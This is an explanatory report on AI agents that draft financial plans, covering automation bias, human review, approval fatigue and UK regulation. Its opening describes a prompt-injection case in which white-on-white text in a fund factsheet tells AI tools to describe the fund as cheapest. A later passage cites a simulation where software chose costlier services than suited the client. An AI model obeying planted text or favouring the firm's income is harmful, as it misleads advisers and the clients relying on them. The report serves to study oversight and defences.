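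*Hidden instructions* are different because somebody plants them. A fund's factsheet might contain white text on a white background that tells AI tools to describe the fund as the cheapest in its class. If the agent obeys, the adviser sees an ordinary sentence about low charges in the plan. She could compare the charge with an independent database, but nothing in the plan would point her to the factsheet. Milsom wrote or selected all the documents in his simulated office, and GDPval's reference files came with the experts' tasks. Neither test included attempts to deceive the agent, so a high score in either is no evidence that it would resist hidden instructions.

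### Why a missing fact is harder to find than a wrong number

A reader can catch a wrong number by comparing it with a statement or redoing the sum, but a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to check. If a client who wants to retire at 62 forgets a third pension from an early job, the agent correctly adds up the other two, and its tax and income projections agree with that total. This consistency makes the plan look more reliable, but it shows only that the agent used the same incomplete record throughout.

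Completeness is also hard because a plan depends on many facts. If a plan uses 20 facts about a client, and each has a 99% chance of being present and correct, the chance that all 20 are present and correct is only about 82%. A reader doesn't know which fact to doubt, or whether the plan needed another fact that it didn't include.

Missing options cause the same difficulty, because the adviser has to think of them herself. She might easily think of a common choice, such as working two more years, but she is less likely to think of a tax relief she has never used.

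A firm can make some omissions visible by requiring an entry even where the agent found nothing. "Debts: none, confirmed with the client on 3 March" and "Debts: not asked" both count as zero in a calculation, but the adviser can see from the second that she needs to call the client. The firm can also compare records that ought to match. For example, a program can flag a client who has had four employers but has only two pensions on file. For strategies, the agent could go through a standard list and give a reason for each one it excluded, so that the adviser can dispute it.

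These lists help only with omissions that someone foresaw. A checklist, like a robo-adviser's questionnaire, can leave out a recent divorce. An agent that reads about the divorce in a letter still has to identify it as relevant.

### Different answers for similar clients

Suppose two clients have the same age, income, savings and attitude to risk, and each has $500,000 invested. The agent suggests 50% in shares for the first and 75% for the second. If shares fall 30%, the first loses $75,000 and the second loses $112,500. Both portfolios might be suitable, since there is often more than one reasonable plan, but nothing about the clients explains the extra $37,500 loss. If the second client asks why she took more risk, the adviser can honestly say only that the software suggested it.

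In Milsom's small experiment, the agent received two wordings of each request with the same data, and in one tax task it made a different mistake with each wording. Two advisers who phrase the same request differently could get different plans for identical clients.

An accuracy score doesn't show how often an agent gives identical clients different plans. Suppose an agent gives the right plan 90% of the time. If its errors are random, then in 100 pairs of identical clients, about 18 pairs would have one client with the right plan and one with a wrong plan. If the errors come from a fixed misunderstanding, 10 pairs would have two wrong plans and no pair would differ. The firm could correct a fixed misunderstanding once and then look for everyone it affected, but with random errors it would have to check each client separately. Someone who reads a single plan can't tell which kind of agent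 produced it.

A firm can test an agent by running the same client's file several times and changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the client's name, the order of the documents or the wording of the request. The plan should stay substantially the same. The firm can then change something that should matter, such as a debt due next year, and see whether the plan changes. Both checks are necessary, because an agent that recommended the same portfolio to everyone would pass the first.

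### What one-off tests leave out

GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. These exclusions make the test practical, but they leave out much of an adviser's work. An adviser uses the firm's own systems and a client's private records, and may know from ten years of conversations that the client agrees to plans they later regret.

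The tests also end when the model submits its work, but advice can continue for decades. Clients marry, fall ill, inherit and change their minds, and the agent has to update the file without losing information that still applies. If it handled these changes correctly in 95% of annual reviews and nobody caught its errors, a client would have about a 60% chance of ten correct reviews in a row. Even on single tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on work that takes a professional under two hours and steadily worse on longer tasks.

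Judging plans by how clients fare years later is very slow because market returns vary so much. Suppose the agent's portfolios earn on average one percentage point a year more than the adviser's, and the gap typically varies by five points from year to year. It would take about 100 years for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling skill from luck. Adding more clients helps only to a limited extent, because they all live through the same markets.

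Some results arrive sooner and depend less on luck. Within a year or two, a firm can see whether clients paid more tax or higher charges than necessary, whether they had to sell investments in a hurry to pay a bill, and how often an adviser had to rewrite a plan because of a fact already in the client's file.

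## Do the people who review prepared options really decide?

When an adviser reviews an agent's plans, the share that reach clients with an error is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she misses. If 5% of plans are wrong and she catches 70% of the errors, 1.5% of plans reach clients with an error. A better agent might get only 1% wrong, but she would then rarely see an error and might stop looking carefully. If she caught only 30% of the errors, 0.7% of plans would reach clients with one.

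Clients are better off with the better agent, but the rate of errors reaching them fell by only about half, while the agent's error rate fell by four-fifths. A smaller improvement in the agent could leave clients worse off. If the agent's error rate fell from 5% to 3% and the adviser's catch rate still fell to 30%, errors would reach clients in 2.1% of cases.

Reviewers can also make good plans worse, for instance by replacing a sound strategy with a more familiar one. The table shows what happens if the adviser wrongly changes 2% of the correct plans.

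| Agent's wrong plans per 1,000 | Share of errors she catches | Errors she misses | Good plans she spoils | Wrong plans that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| 30 | 30% | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 20 | 27 |

On these illustrative figures, review reduces the number of wrong plans that reach clients only with the weakest agent. With the other two, more wrong plans reach clients than without review. But this count gives every error equal weight, and review may still be well worth the adviser's time if she misses ten small errors but stops a client from selling a home too early. Experiments have measured how often reviewers miss errors and how often they reject good answers, but mostly outside finance.

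### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. An adviser may approve a plan that uses the wrong tax rate, or never ask about a debt because the plan omits it.

Much of the older evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in which people did a task with different amounts of automation. People with more automation did better while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

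Onnasch and colleagues also looked at which part of the task the machine did. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and how well people recovered was −0.34 across the nine experiments that measured recovery, and −0.90 where the extra automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action. A correlation of −1 would mean that people always recovered worse with more automation. One explanation is that people stay more aware of what is going on when they choose actions themselves. The −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

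An agent that prepares options is close to this boundary. If it only lays out costs and risks, the adviser does more of the choosing than if it also recommends an option, and on this evidence she would cope better when the agent was wrong.

Griffiths and colleagues tested a similar difference with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student worked out which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software found the dangerous pairs and moved one aircraft in each. The software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students who judged the highlighted pairs resolved the missed conflicts faster than the other group. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual.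 Unlike an agent that only prepares options, the software that moved aircraft also carried out the action it selected, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two steps.

How far such results apply to financial advice is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. An adviser also has days rather than seconds to respond, which should help her. But no alarm alerts her to a pension missing from a plan, whereas one eventually sounds when two aircraft are on a collision course.

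Some laboratory work supports having the person and the machine share the selection of options. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* reports that one of the best arrangements in Kaber and Endsley's research had the two monitor, plan and select options together while the person made the final decision. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that a medium level of automation is generally best, because each added step of automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk. An adviser could share in the selection by adding her own strategy to the list, which would also give her something to compare with the agent's strategies.

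### Do people and AI do better together?

An adviser can miss some errors and still be useful if she and the agent do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination did better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

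Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
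| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people working alone. The −0.35 figure is less certain because it comes from only 171 results. Most of the experiments did not test the AI by itself.

An adviser working with an AI agent can make better choices than she would alone, but worse ones than the agent would alone. Suppose she picks the right plan 70% of the time, the agent 90%, and the two together 85%. The agent has raised her accuracy by 15 percentage points, but her clients get the right plan 5 points less often than if she had followed the agent every time. This explains how Vaccaro and colleagues could find in 2026 that people gained most from AI when the AI outperformed them.

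The comparison with people alone is encouraging, and it matters most to a firm that must have an adviser sign every recommendation. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone shows what the firm might gain by changing how its advisers use the agent. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. For an adviser, this could mean spending less time redoing sums and more time on information the agent can't access, such as whether a client would hate to leave her flat.

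Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons between ways of working exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain what they found. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages can't predict how one advisory firm would fare. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step as a sanity check.

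### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve an agent's actions all day may start approving them out of habit. The best data on this come from software development, where agents have been heavily used for longer than in finance.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, although people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

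Watching an agent this way works only if the person can see when its work goes wrong. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but an adviser gets no such signal when the agent leaves out a client's pension.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This may be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless. To test whether people refuse dangerous requests, a research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

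An adviser who caught 13.6% of errors would let 43 of every 50 wrong plans through. But the testers had less reason to be careful than an adviser, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss, since all the testers worked under the same conditions.

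According to the same announcement, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People seem to engage more with a plan than with one of many requests to run a command, perhaps because plans come up less often and people have a view on what they want. This is encouraging for agents that prepare options, because a shortlist of strategies is much more like a plan than a command request. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove good judgement, since some of the rejected plans may have been fine.

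A firm can use this difference when it designs its approval gates. If an agent asks an adviser to approve 40 small steps a year for each of 150 clients, she gets 6,000 requests. If hard limits cover the routine steps and she approves only one shortlist and one set of trades per client, she gets 300 requests and can spend 20 times as long on each in the same total hours.

### How people respond to financial advice from AI

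In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an AI's recommendation ends up in a portfolio. They asked 400 employees in South Korea with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, and could revise their allocation. Half the recommendations came with a short rationale.

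Most people (81%) revised their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the change it suggested. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the final portfolios. If the aggressive recommendation had 40 percentage points more in shares than the conservative one, the final portfolios would be about 15 points apart. The employees who saw the aggressive advice took more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk.

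This pass-through measures the AI's real authority, from 0% if the advice had no effect on the decision to 100% if it determined the decision entirely. By this measure, the employees kept most of the authority, but chance still determined a good part of the risk they took, because Choi and colleagues had assigned the recommendations at random.

The short rationale made no detectable difference to how much people followed the advice. If the same is true of advisers, a firm can't expect a paragraph of reasons below each strategy to make them more selective.

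The style of advice may influence people more than its stated source. In an experiment reported in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 US adults judged advice on eight financial decisions. The recommendation stayed the same, but the wording resembled that of an AI, an expert or an online community, and the source label varied separately. Style affected people's judgements of the message and its safety more than the label did, and they preferred the expert style even without labels. An agent can write even bad plans in an expert style, so a professional tone should give a reviewer little reassurance.

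Both experiments tested members of the public, who may be easier to influence than professionals. Professionals are sometimes too hard to influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites several studies in which people often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. In one laboratory experiment it covers, participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they remained significantly less accurate than the algorithm.

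Judges who often override an algorithm have real authority, but they may not use it well. An adviser could likewise reject half of an agent's plans and be mistaken in most of those rejections.

None of these studies observed licensed advisers reviewing plans that an agent had drafted for their own clients, and the results could be very different in that setting. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, argues that experiments with online workers miss what real decision-makers know and how their institutions work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did.

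### Recording your own view first

The simplest remedy is to have the adviser write down her own view before she sees the agent's. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which people who decided first were less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. In one experiment, people who had made a provisional decision were 65% more likely to revise their answers, though they were no more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answer first.

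Asking experts to decide before they see the AI's advice can lead them to use it too little. In studies of radiologists reading X-rays, those who decided first relied less on the AI's advice even when it was more accurate than they were. An experienced adviser might similarly keep her first idea even when the AI's option is better.

The AI still influences people who decide before seeing its recommendation. The employees in the pension experiment had all chosen a portfolio first, and 37% of the difference still passed through to their final choices. Choosing first may have lowered that figure, but the experiment had no group that saw the recommendation first for comparison.

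An adviser can record her view without drafting a whole plan. She could note roughly how much the client should hold in shares, whether the client should keep the flat, and what would make a plan unacceptable. At ten minutes per client, this would take 25 hours a year for 150 clients. The firm could also use the notes to see how often the agent's list changed her mind, and whether the changes were improvements.

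### Prompts that force thought

Other designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. The software may hide the recommendation until the user asks for it, make the user wait 30 seconds, or show an explanation without the recommendation. Le and colleagues report that such designs have reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the recommendation, but that they take longer and users trust them less.

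Making people think harder doesn't guarantee that they reach a better answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose software flags uncertain predictions so that a person looks more closely. The flag may help if the model wrongly rates someone as high risk because it has seen few similar applicants, since the lender may know something the data don't show. But if the model rates the applicant as low risk and the lender overrides it because of prejudice, the applicant loses a loan that the software alone would have granted. A firm that adds such prompts should therefore check which clients' plans change afterwards, and in which direction.

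### Evidence for and against every option

Miller proposed a bigger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision aids give an answer and then the reasons for it. In his alternative, *evaluative AI*, the software gives evidence for and against each option the person is considering, and doesn't necessarily recommend any of them. For the client with a tax bill, it would give the evidence for and against selling shares, selling bonds and borrowing, and leave the adviser to weigh them.

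Le and colleagues tested this with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A simple model also made a prediction for each of the 12 houses, and half of its predictions were wrong. One group saw the prediction and the evidence behind it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The final column of the table gives estimates for a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, assuming people behaved the same way.

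| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Both mistakes together, model wrong half the time | Both mistakes together, model wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 45.8% | 20.6% |
| Evidence for the prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 47.7% | 41.9% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53.3% | 24.4% | 38.9% | 25.9% |

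Showing evidence for every price gave the best result in the experiment, and it took people no longer. But with these rates, it does better than a recommendation only if the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time. Disagreement does more harm when the model is more accurate, because people who disagree with it are then usually wrong.

A firm can't apply the 24% directly to its own agent, since advisers would behave differently from the public and would probably adjust to a more accurate agent. The calculation suggests using different designs for different parts of a plan. The agent can state the tax due, because software can check whether the figure is right. When the question is whether to keep the flat, accuracy means little because the answer depends on what the client wants, so the agent can lay out the evidence without making a recommendation.

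The approach also fails when the evidence is misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price although the correct answer was high, and every participant whose written explanation the researchers analysed chose medium. Similarly, an agent working from a wrong figure in the client's record would repeat the mistake in its case for and against each option.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Evaluative AI therefore suits important decisions where there is time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. An adviser who has twice as many clients as before may be close to making decisions at that scale.

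### Planted errors

A firm can measure how well its advisers review drafts by planting errors in some of them, much as Anthropic's vendor did with the dangerous command. If an adviser catches 14 of 20 planted errors in a year, her catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If ten advisers together catch 140 of 200, the range for the group narrows to roughly 63% to 76%.

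Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. If an agent gets 1% of plans wrong, an adviser with 150 clients would see one or two real errors a year. Planting ten more would make checking the plans worth her time.

The planted errors need to resemble the ones the firm worries about, so the firm should delete facts and leave out good strategies as well as insert wrong sums. It must keep these errors from reaching clients, so approving a doctored plan should trigger a warning and never a trade. Advisers should know that the firm plants errors, even if they don't know when, or they might reasonably conclude that it is trying to trick them.

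### Restricting the person to a computed set

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) instead limited the person's options. They had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. An AI trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the player could choose only among the tiles with the best scores.

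A single setting controls how many tiles the player may choose from. Suppose four tiles score 1.00, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.60. With the setting at 0.1, the player can pick any tile within 0.1 of the best, which gives three choices. At 0 the AI in effect decides alone, and at 1 the player has a free choice. (The system also adds a little randomness to the scores, which makes results change smoothly with the setting, so an algorithm can find the best value with fewer games.)

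The best results came with a setting of about 0.1, where players did about 30% better than people playing freely and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. The 2.3% gain is small but unusual, because people working with AI more often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The AI presumably ruled out the bad moves, and the players chose well among moves it rated almost equally.

This is the closest of these experiments to a shortlist, and it supports the idea that software can narrow the choice and still leave the person something useful to do. But Straitouri and colleagues describe the game as a toy, and it is easier than financial advice. The AI and the player had the same goal, to save as many tiles as possible, whereas a firm's agent may also weigh the firm's income. The researchers could also tune the setting on thousands of games that ended quickly. A wealth management firm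 would have to wait years for its results, and couldn't agree on a single score for them.

The player also gets no choice when one tile scores far above the others. An agent that prepared financial plans this way would sometimes present only one, and it would do so when it was most confident. If it was confident because a debt was missing from its data, the adviser would have no other plan to compare with. A firm could use the same scoring without limiting the adviser's options, by showing her the closely rated strategies first and letting her open the rest.

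### Juniors who never build a plan

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could have done the work herself. Today's senior advisers learned to do that work by building plans, but a junior who joins a firm where an agent prepares the plans may only ever read them.

We can learn little from the research so far about how this affects her skills. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Griffiths and colleagues tested students who had practised the task by hand the same day, so the slower recovery with more automation wasn't caused by skills fading over years.

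The concern is reasonable even without a measured effect. Suppose a junior adviser used to build 40 plans a year, and her successor builds four while the agent drafts the rest. The successor would need ten years to build as many plans as her predecessor built in one. She might see many more plans and become good at comparing them, but she would get less practice in recognizing what a plan needs before seeing a draft.

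The firm may not notice this loss of skill for years, because its senior advisers still catch errors. If the agent gets 5% of plans wrong and the catch rate falls from 70% to 30% as those advisers retire, the number of wrong plans that reach clients rises from 15 to 35 per 1,000. The agent's error rate would have to fall to about 2% to bring that number back to 15. That may well happen, given how fast models have improved, but the firm would then depend on the agent for a skill its staff used to have.

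A firm can protect some of this practice by having juniors build a quarter of their plans without the agent and then compare them with its draft. A junior who prepares 40 plans a year would build ten this way, which takes 30 hours at three hours each. The comparison also gives juniors feedback that earlier trainees often had to wait for. Cognitive forcing may help too. Le and colleagues mention that researchers have proposed it partly to help people learn more from an AI, and giving an explanation without an answer resembles what a good trainer does.

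### Should a person keep the final choice?

The best argument for having a human decide is that she may know something the software doesn't. *Man and machine* describes a study in which researchers tried to explain why some judges outperformed others. They took a model of the judges' decisions and added details from the case reports, including whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. With these details, the model predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges had apparently used such information consistently. An adviser who remembers how a client reacted to the last market fall has the same kind of advantage.

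Users of coding agents have this advantage as well. When people interrupted Claude Code, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). When the agent stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to let users choose between proposed approaches.

A person can also explain a decision to the client and answer for it, which clients may value for its own sake.

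Human judgement also brings its own errors. *Man and machine* cites evidence linking race to longer sentences for Black convicts, which suggests that prejudice may explain some of the judges' departures from the algorithm. An adviser may likewise favour strategies she knows, or products that pay her firm more. If the agent is better than she is at a task, her changes will on average make its work worse, as in the experiments where AI beat people.

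These arguments apply to different parts of the decision. A firm that lets an adviser overrule a well-tested tax calculation on a hunch is probably harming its clients. The case for giving her the final say is strongest where the answer depends on what the client wants and she has talked to the client, because otherwise she, like the agent, is guessing.

A firm could test whether its advisers really decide by using its own cases and randomly varying which of two about equally good strategies the agent lists first. If advisers pick a strategy 70% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the order alone changes the choice in about a quarter of cases. The test wouldn't put any client in a worse plan, as long as the two strategies really are close in quality.

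It is harder to establish whether clients do better with a human decision-maker. *Discretion in the Loop* suggests randomly assigning advisers to students to separate the effect of human discretion from that of the software, and keeping records of what the software produced and how advisers used it. A wealth management firm could do the same with clients, and compare plans from advisers alone, from the agent alone with a check for legality, and from the two together. Avoidable tax would be a good early measure. If 10% of clients in one group and 6% in another paid avoidable tax, the firm would need about 720 clients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each adviser had 150 clients, that would be only five advisers per group. Because each adviser's habits affect all her clients, the firm would need considerably more of both.

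## What do financial rules require when an agent prepares the advice?

Most financial rules were written when people both prepared and gave advice. They still apply when an agent prepares the advice, so a firm has to know when the agent's output counts as regulated advice and what its advisers and managers must do before a client acts on it. In the UK, the FCA took up both questions in 2026. The EU and Swiss suitability rules are older, and they differ on what an adviser must do when information about a client is missing.

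### When does a shortlist become advice?

A UK business needs the FCA's authorisation for activities inside the *regulatory perimeter*. Mills explains that a business is inside the perimeter if it carries out a specified activity, such as giving advice, relating to a specified product or investment, and does so "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The same test applies whether a person or a program does the work. The Treasury sets the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

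The definition may cover less than a client expects. It covers advice to merge two pensions, but probably not advice to keep working until 65, because a job isn't an investment. The three strategies for the 58-year-old client, who has two pensions and a flat, combine both kinds of advice, so a firm would be wise to treat the whole shortlist as regulated.

*When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, sets out four kinds of help, of which advice is the most heavily regulated. Client protection and cost both rise from each kind to the next. The wording in the table is invented, and a lawyer would want to see the whole conversation before classifying any of it.

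| Kind of help | What the client might read |
|---|---|
| Education | "Merging pensions can reduce charges, but some older pensions carry guarantees that you would lose." |
| Guidance | "You could merge your two pensions, leave them alone or move one of them. Here is what each choice would cost." |
| Targeted support | "We suggest this ready-made plan for people in their late fifties who have several small pensions." |
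| Advice | "You should merge your pensions into this fund, because you want to stop work at 62 and keep your flat." |

Targeted support, which the FCA introduced in April 2026, lets a firm make a recommendation to a group of people with common characteristics, whereas advice is a recommendation to one person based on that person's circumstances.

According to Mills, guidance can narrow the options as long as it stops short of a personalised recommendation. It is unclear whether an agent's shortlist meets that condition. If the agent drops nine of twelve strategies because they cost more than a fixed limit, the result looks like guidance. If it drops them because of the client's income, her flat and her fear of losses, the remaining three are already tailored to her. If it also marks one of the three "best for you", that is almost certainly advice.

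### One agent, three settings

The uncertainty matters a great deal when the agent talks to the client, but much less when an adviser uses the same agent, because she is going to give regulated advice anyway.

| | The adviser uses the agent | The firm offers the agent to the client | The client asks a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client receives | The adviser's recommendation | The agent's shortlist | The chatbot's answer |
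| Is it regulated advice? | Yes, when the adviser recommends an investment to this client | Yes, if the shortlist amounts to a personal recommendation | The chatbot usually operates outside the perimeter, even if its answer is personal |
| Who can correct it first | The adviser | Nobody, unless the firm adds a check | Nobody at a regulated firm |

In the first setting, the agent's draft is an internal document. UK suitability rules apply to the recommendation the adviser makes from it, just as they would if a trainee had written it. If she passes on the agent's choice without reading it, the recommendation is still hers and the firm's.

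When an agent deals with clients without an adviser, its own words may be the recommendation. The firm then has to either limit the agent to guidance or make sure, without an adviser's help, that what it tells each client is suitable. Targeted support sits between guidance and advice, and lets a firm make suggestions to a client based on the group she belongs to. But an agent is useful largely because it can consider how she differs from that group, and once it uses those differences to recommend a product, it is probably giving advice.

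A general-purpose chatbot can give the client an equally personal answer with far fewer duties. Hassans points out that the chatbot's developer hasn't set out to give financial advice and the user hasn't engaged anyone, so it's an open question whether the chatbot acts "by way of business". Regulated firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering similar help. Their complaint is partly commercial, but a firm may need a different permission to add one sentence of personal recommendation to its website, while a chatbot can add that sentence to any answer.

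Consumers often don't know which protections they have. About 26% of people in Mills's research trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. Only 40% of consumers know they would have no recourse after acting on advice from such a tool, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

### The review of the perimeter

Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA review how people use general-purpose AI for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might follow. He suggested doing so within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. Mills could only recommend the review, and the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists all seven of his recommendations as matters for its Board to consider. The law firm A&O Shearman treated the recommendation as a commitment in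 *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), writing that the FCA "will review" the perimeter.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave its response on 19 October in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). The FCA was immediately putting six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The seventh was a public AI service to help people manage their money, and the FCA will build on existing projects instead. The six therefore include the recommendation on the perimeter, but the main step Rusu announced was a call for AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to their models' answers about money.

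Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) infers from the speech that the FCA won't ask the government to extend the regulatory perimeter to general-purpose models. That inference may be premature, since the six months had not run out. On 4 November, Hassans still described the review as something Mills had recommended, which suggests the FCA had not yet published one.

A disclaimer can correct a client's belief that she could claim compensation, but it doesn't improve the plan above it. It is unclear whether AI providers have to comply. Mondaq mentions that the FCA could make them comply through the designated activities regime, which lets it write rules for some activities of companies it doesn't otherwise regulate. The Treasury would first have to designate the activity.

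Hassans suggests a middle course between leaving chatbots alone and regulating all of them, in which a regulator could permit an AI system to make personal recommendations for a few defined products or kinds of customer, then widen the permission as evidence of its reliability builds up. For the client with two pensions, a system might first get permission to recommend whether to merge simple workplace pensions, and only later to advise on selling property to fund retirement. Someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough and who should collect it. The tests of AI advice so far are probably too narrow to serve as that evidence.

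### Which UK rules come under strain

Mills rated how well five parts of the UK framework would function as AI takes over more of the work. He used his version of the five autonomy levels, each named after the human's role.

| Part of the framework | Level at which it gets harder to apply | Level at which it comes under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience | Operator | Approver |
| Regulatory perimeter | Collaborator | Consultant |
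| Boundary between advice and guidance | Consultant | Approver |
| Senior Managers Regime | Approver | Observer |
| Consumer Duty | Approver | Observer |

An agent that prepares options is roughly at the consultant level, where the AI recommends and the human decides. The regulatory perimeter and the boundary between advice and guidance already cause problems at that level, but mainly because people use AI without an adviser. Mills thinks the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which govern the adviser's firm, still work well there. If he is right, a firm can avoid most of the unsettled legal questions by keeping the choice with an adviser.

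His ratings are judgements based partly on written submissions and meetings, and many of the people he heard from work for regulated firms. No firm argued for changing how senior managers are held accountable. This shows that the industry can accept the present system, but it doesn't show that the system protects clients.

### The Consumer Duty

The *Consumer Duty* requires UK firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm's products and services must meet customers' needs and give fair value, and its communications must help customers make timely, properly informed decisions.

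The fair value requirement affects how a firm can set an agent's objective. In the simulation by Kurz and colleagues, the software usually chose a more expensive service than the one that was best for the client. A UK firm with such a result would have to show that the more expensive service was worth its price to the client. It couldn't justify the choice just by pointing to the software's formula, since the firm chose that formula.

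The part of the duty about informed decisions affects what the client sees. She doesn't necessarily need the whole shortlist, but if the adviser presents only the plan to sell the flat, she may not realise that going part-time would let her keep it. The adviser could describe the main alternative and what it would cost in a sentence or two.

Firms also need evidence that clients understand what they receive. The FCA found that some firms had assumed their AI's output was clear without testing it on different groups of consumers, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Another firm, which used AI to refine its replies to complaints, first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Agents write fluently, so an adviser who knows the subject may overestimate how much a client understands. A firm could ask a few clients to explain in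 their own words what a suitability letter recommends and what they might lose.

Mills expects the duty to become harder to apply once clients authorise prepared actions, and harder still when AI makes thousands of small decisions for them. A client has a fair chance of understanding a single plan she approves, but if she consents once to continuous management by an agent, she can't know in advance which decisions she has agreed to.

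### Which manager is accountable?

Under the *Senior Managers Regime*, named individuals are personally accountable for areas of a firm's business. Each person's Statement of Responsibilities sets out those areas, and they must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in them.

This manager usually has a different job from the adviser, who reviews the shortlist and judges whether a plan suits a client. The manager is responsible for the conditions the adviser works under, such as which agent the firm bought, how many clients each adviser has, and whether anyone measures the errors that advisers miss. If an adviser has 150 clients and no time to check their plans, the manager is responsible for setting that workload, even though the adviser may also be careless.

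Mills sees another benefit in personal accountability. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat penalties as a cost of doing business. If, for example, it could save £2 million by cutting review time and expected to pay £1 million in fines, it might go ahead. A senior manager who could personally face sanctions has a good reason to refuse.

Mills considers accountability clear at the consultant level, although it may require "effective human challenge" of what the AI produces. This condition matters more than its brief mention suggests, because the regime can identify who is accountable for a decision even when nobody has examined it. In the coding experiment, most of the professional testers approved a dangerous command, although each had clear formal responsibility for the approval. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the regime settles who has formal authority, but real authority has to be established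 case by case.

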